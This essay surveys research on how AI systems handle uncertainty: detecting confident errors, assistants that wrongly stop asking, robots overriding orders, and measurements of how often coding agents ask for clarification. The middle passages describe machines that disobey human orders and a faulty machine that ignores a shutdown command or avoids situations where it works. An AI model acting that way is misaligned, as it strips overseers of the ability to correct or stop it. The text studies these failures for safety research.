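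According to *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data* (2024), Attenberg and colleagues turned the search for a model's errors into a kind of game for people and found that the errors formed patterns. Vandenhof later showed crowdworkers simple rules that approximated the model's confident predictions and had them look for exceptions.

Lakkaraju and colleagues automated the choice of where to look:

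1. They take only the cases that the model has confidently assigned to one class.
2. They divide these into groups with similar features and similar confidence.
3. They have a person check one case from each group.
4. From then on, they check a case from the group with the highest sum of two numbers, its success rate so far and a bonus that is larger for groups they have sampled less.

The success rate gives more weight to recent checks, because each error found leaves fewer in the group. The method works only if confident errors cluster and the available features can tell the clusters apart. Lakkaraju and colleagues point out that without such features, no method could do better than searching blindly.

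When confident errors cluster, sampling from each group first can find many more of them. Suppose the misleading model's 9,000 sure outputs fall into ten groups of 900, and all 360 confident errors are in one group. Checking 20 outputs from each group takes 200 checks and finds about 8 errors, all in that group. If the reviewers spend their other 800 checks there, they find about 320 more. The total is about 328, compared with 20 from checking the unsure outputs and 38 from checking at random. If the errors were spread evenly across the groups, the same 1,000 checks would find only about 40.

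### Assistants that stop asking

A model can also be uncertain about what a person wants. An assistant that learns someone's preferences can ask when it is uncertain and otherwise act alone. But if its model can't represent the person's true preferences, asking may only make it certain of a wrong answer.

Suppose an assistant books flights and assumes that its user cares about either price or speed. It repeatedly offers a pair of flights, one cheaper and one faster, and expects the user to pick the one that matches their priority 90% of the time. But the user only wants to avoid early departures, and the later flight is the cheaper one in 60% of the pairs.

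Each choice of the cheaper flight multiplies the odds in favour of "price" by 9 (0.9/0.1), and each choice of the faster one divides them by 9. After 20 questions, the user has picked the cheaper flight about 12 times and the faster one about 8. The assistant started from even odds, so its odds that the user cares about price are now 9⁴, or 6,561 to 1.

Bayes' rule compares the hypotheses only with each other. If the user cared about price, the chance of them picking the faster flight eight or more times would be about 1 in 2,400. But such choices would be even less likely from someone who cared about speed, so "price" comes out as more probable. The expected information from another question has fallen from 0.53 bits to about 0.0004. An assistant that asks only when it expects to learn something will now stop asking and book the cheaper flight every time, which is wrong 40% of the time.

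*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a related problem in which a person gives a robot orders. Each action has several features, and its value to the person is a weighted sum of them. The person usually orders the best action but sometimes makes mistakes. The robot estimates the weights from past orders, then takes the action with the highest estimated value, even if the person has ordered a different one.

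If the robot's model is right, acting on its best estimate can only help on average, because the robot overrules mistaken orders. In simulations by Milli and colleagues with ten actions and ten features, a robot with the right features earned more than one that always obeyed, and it obeyed less as it learned. A robot with some features missing obeyed less than it should have and could earn less than the always-obedient robot. A robot with irrelevant features added obeyed more than it would have with the right model, but still earned more than the always-obedient robot. They conclude that having too many features is far safer than having too few.

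A small example shows why missing features lead to disobedience. Suppose a robot can take three actions, with feature values (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). No choice of weights makes the middle action the single best. If a person orders that action because it is quieter, and noise isn't among the robot's features, the robot can only interpret the order as a mistake.

Orders can also fail to change a machine's decision when the error is in a part of the model that it treats as certain. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows this for machines that learn what a person values while acting on the person's behalf. The machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. Only the person knows whether θ is 0 or 1, and the two are equally likely, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a programming error has changed the minus sign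 to a plus.

A faulty machine assigns the risky action a value of 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the person tells it about θ. In the 5% of cases where the machine is faulty and θ is 1, the person loses 50, which lowers the average result by 2.5. The other cases can't make up for this loss because no outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is negative whatever orders the person gives.

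Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty machine values shutting down at 0 and so carries on. Earlier theorems showed that a machine uncertain about what people value has reason to accept correction. Carey points out that those theorems assume the machine's beliefs are otherwise right. Here the machine is unsure about θ but certain of the formula, and the formula is wrong.

If the designers instead program the machine to obey the shutdown command regardless of its estimates, the person can guarantee an average result of 0.9. In another version of the game, the faulty machine can avoid the situation in which the command works, and the losses return. Carey chose these numbers to show that uncertainty about values may not be enough to make a machine accept correction, so they are not evidence of how often this would happen.

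### Noticing that no hypothesis fits

A learner could also check whether any of its hypotheses explains what people do. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot arm carrying a cup. A person pushes the arm down to keep the cup close to the table, but none of the robot's hypotheses about what people care about includes distance from the table. A standard learner would take the push as evidence for whichever hypothesis fits best, even though none fits well.

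Bobu and colleagues have the robot estimate a second quantity, β, along with the person's preferences θ. The model assumes that people choose a movement u with a probability proportional to

exp(−β × cost of u under θ).

People nearly always choose low-cost movements when β is high, and move at random when β is zero. If the person's movements have a high cost under every θ, the most plausible explanation is a low β. The robot treats this as low "situational confidence" and learns less from the push.

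The flight assistant could do something similar by estimating how reliably its user follows a priority, instead of assuming 90%. The user picked the cheaper flight 12 times out of 20, so the best estimate is 60%. Each pick then changes the odds by a factor of only 1.5. The same answers give odds of 1.5⁴, or about 5 to 1, instead of 6,561 to 1.

This makes the assistant less certain but doesn't give it a reason to ask more. If answers are only 60% reliable, another question of the same kind provides about 0.016 bits of information, far less than the first one seemed to provide. An assistant that asks questions only to gain information would still stop asking, so it would need a separate rule for handling unreliable answers, such as asking an open question ("what made you choose this flight?") or leaving the booking to the user.

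Milli and colleagues tested a rule of this sort. Their robot obeys its first ten orders, even when its model favors a different action. It checks each order separately and counts those that some set of weights could explain. If the share of explainable orders is well below one, the model is probably missing features, and the robot keeps obeying. In simulations, this robot earned more reward than the original robot when features were missing and did just as well when none were.

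Both methods can mistake a preference missing from the model for carelessness. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a robot may explain an input fairly well with the wrong hypothesis and treat the rest as noise, especially if it has many hypotheses to choose from. It would then need many more inputs, and more varied ones, to discover that no single hypothesis explains them all. In the flight example, the user picks the faster flight whenever the cheaper one leaves early, whereas a careless user would pick it at random times. The assistant could notice this pattern only if it recorded departure times.

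### How often do deployed agents ask?

Coding agents provide the best recent data on when deployed systems ask for help. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 500,000 sessions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. In a sample of its stops, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches, the most common reason, and only 13% were to clarify a vague or incomplete request.

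The agent asks more questions on harder tasks, which suggests it has some sense of its own uncertainty. Anthropic cautions that it may still stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Claude itself also classified the reasons for stopping.

Outside researchers found that Claude Code asked fewer questions. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share them. Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted it in 4.5% and objected to its work afterwards in about 46%. These developers may not be typical users. Their objections also don't prove that the agent should have asked more. Many were reports that the code didn't work, and a question about the user's wishes might not have prevented that.

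Researchers need tasks with known missing information to test whether agents ask at the right times. *CLEAT* (2026) trained an agent to ask when instructions were vague, and the agent asked in 85.6% of those cases. It was right about whether to ask in 84% of all cases, including those with complete instructions. Other methods that asked about equally often could differ widely in accuracy, so the number of questions alone is a poor measure.

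*CONTRA* (2026) reports that coding agents often miss necessary questions when they decide for themselves whether to ask, while an earlier method, ClarifyGPT, asks many unnecessary ones. ClarifyGPT writes several programs for the same request and asks about the points where they behave differently. CONTRA also checks that each possible question is relevant and still unanswered, and that different answers would lead to programs that behave differently. It had the best balance between asking necessary questions and avoiding unnecessary ones with all four agents tested. However, if every program the model writes rests on the same misunderstanding, a method that relies on differences between programs will find none, and the agent will have no reason to ask.
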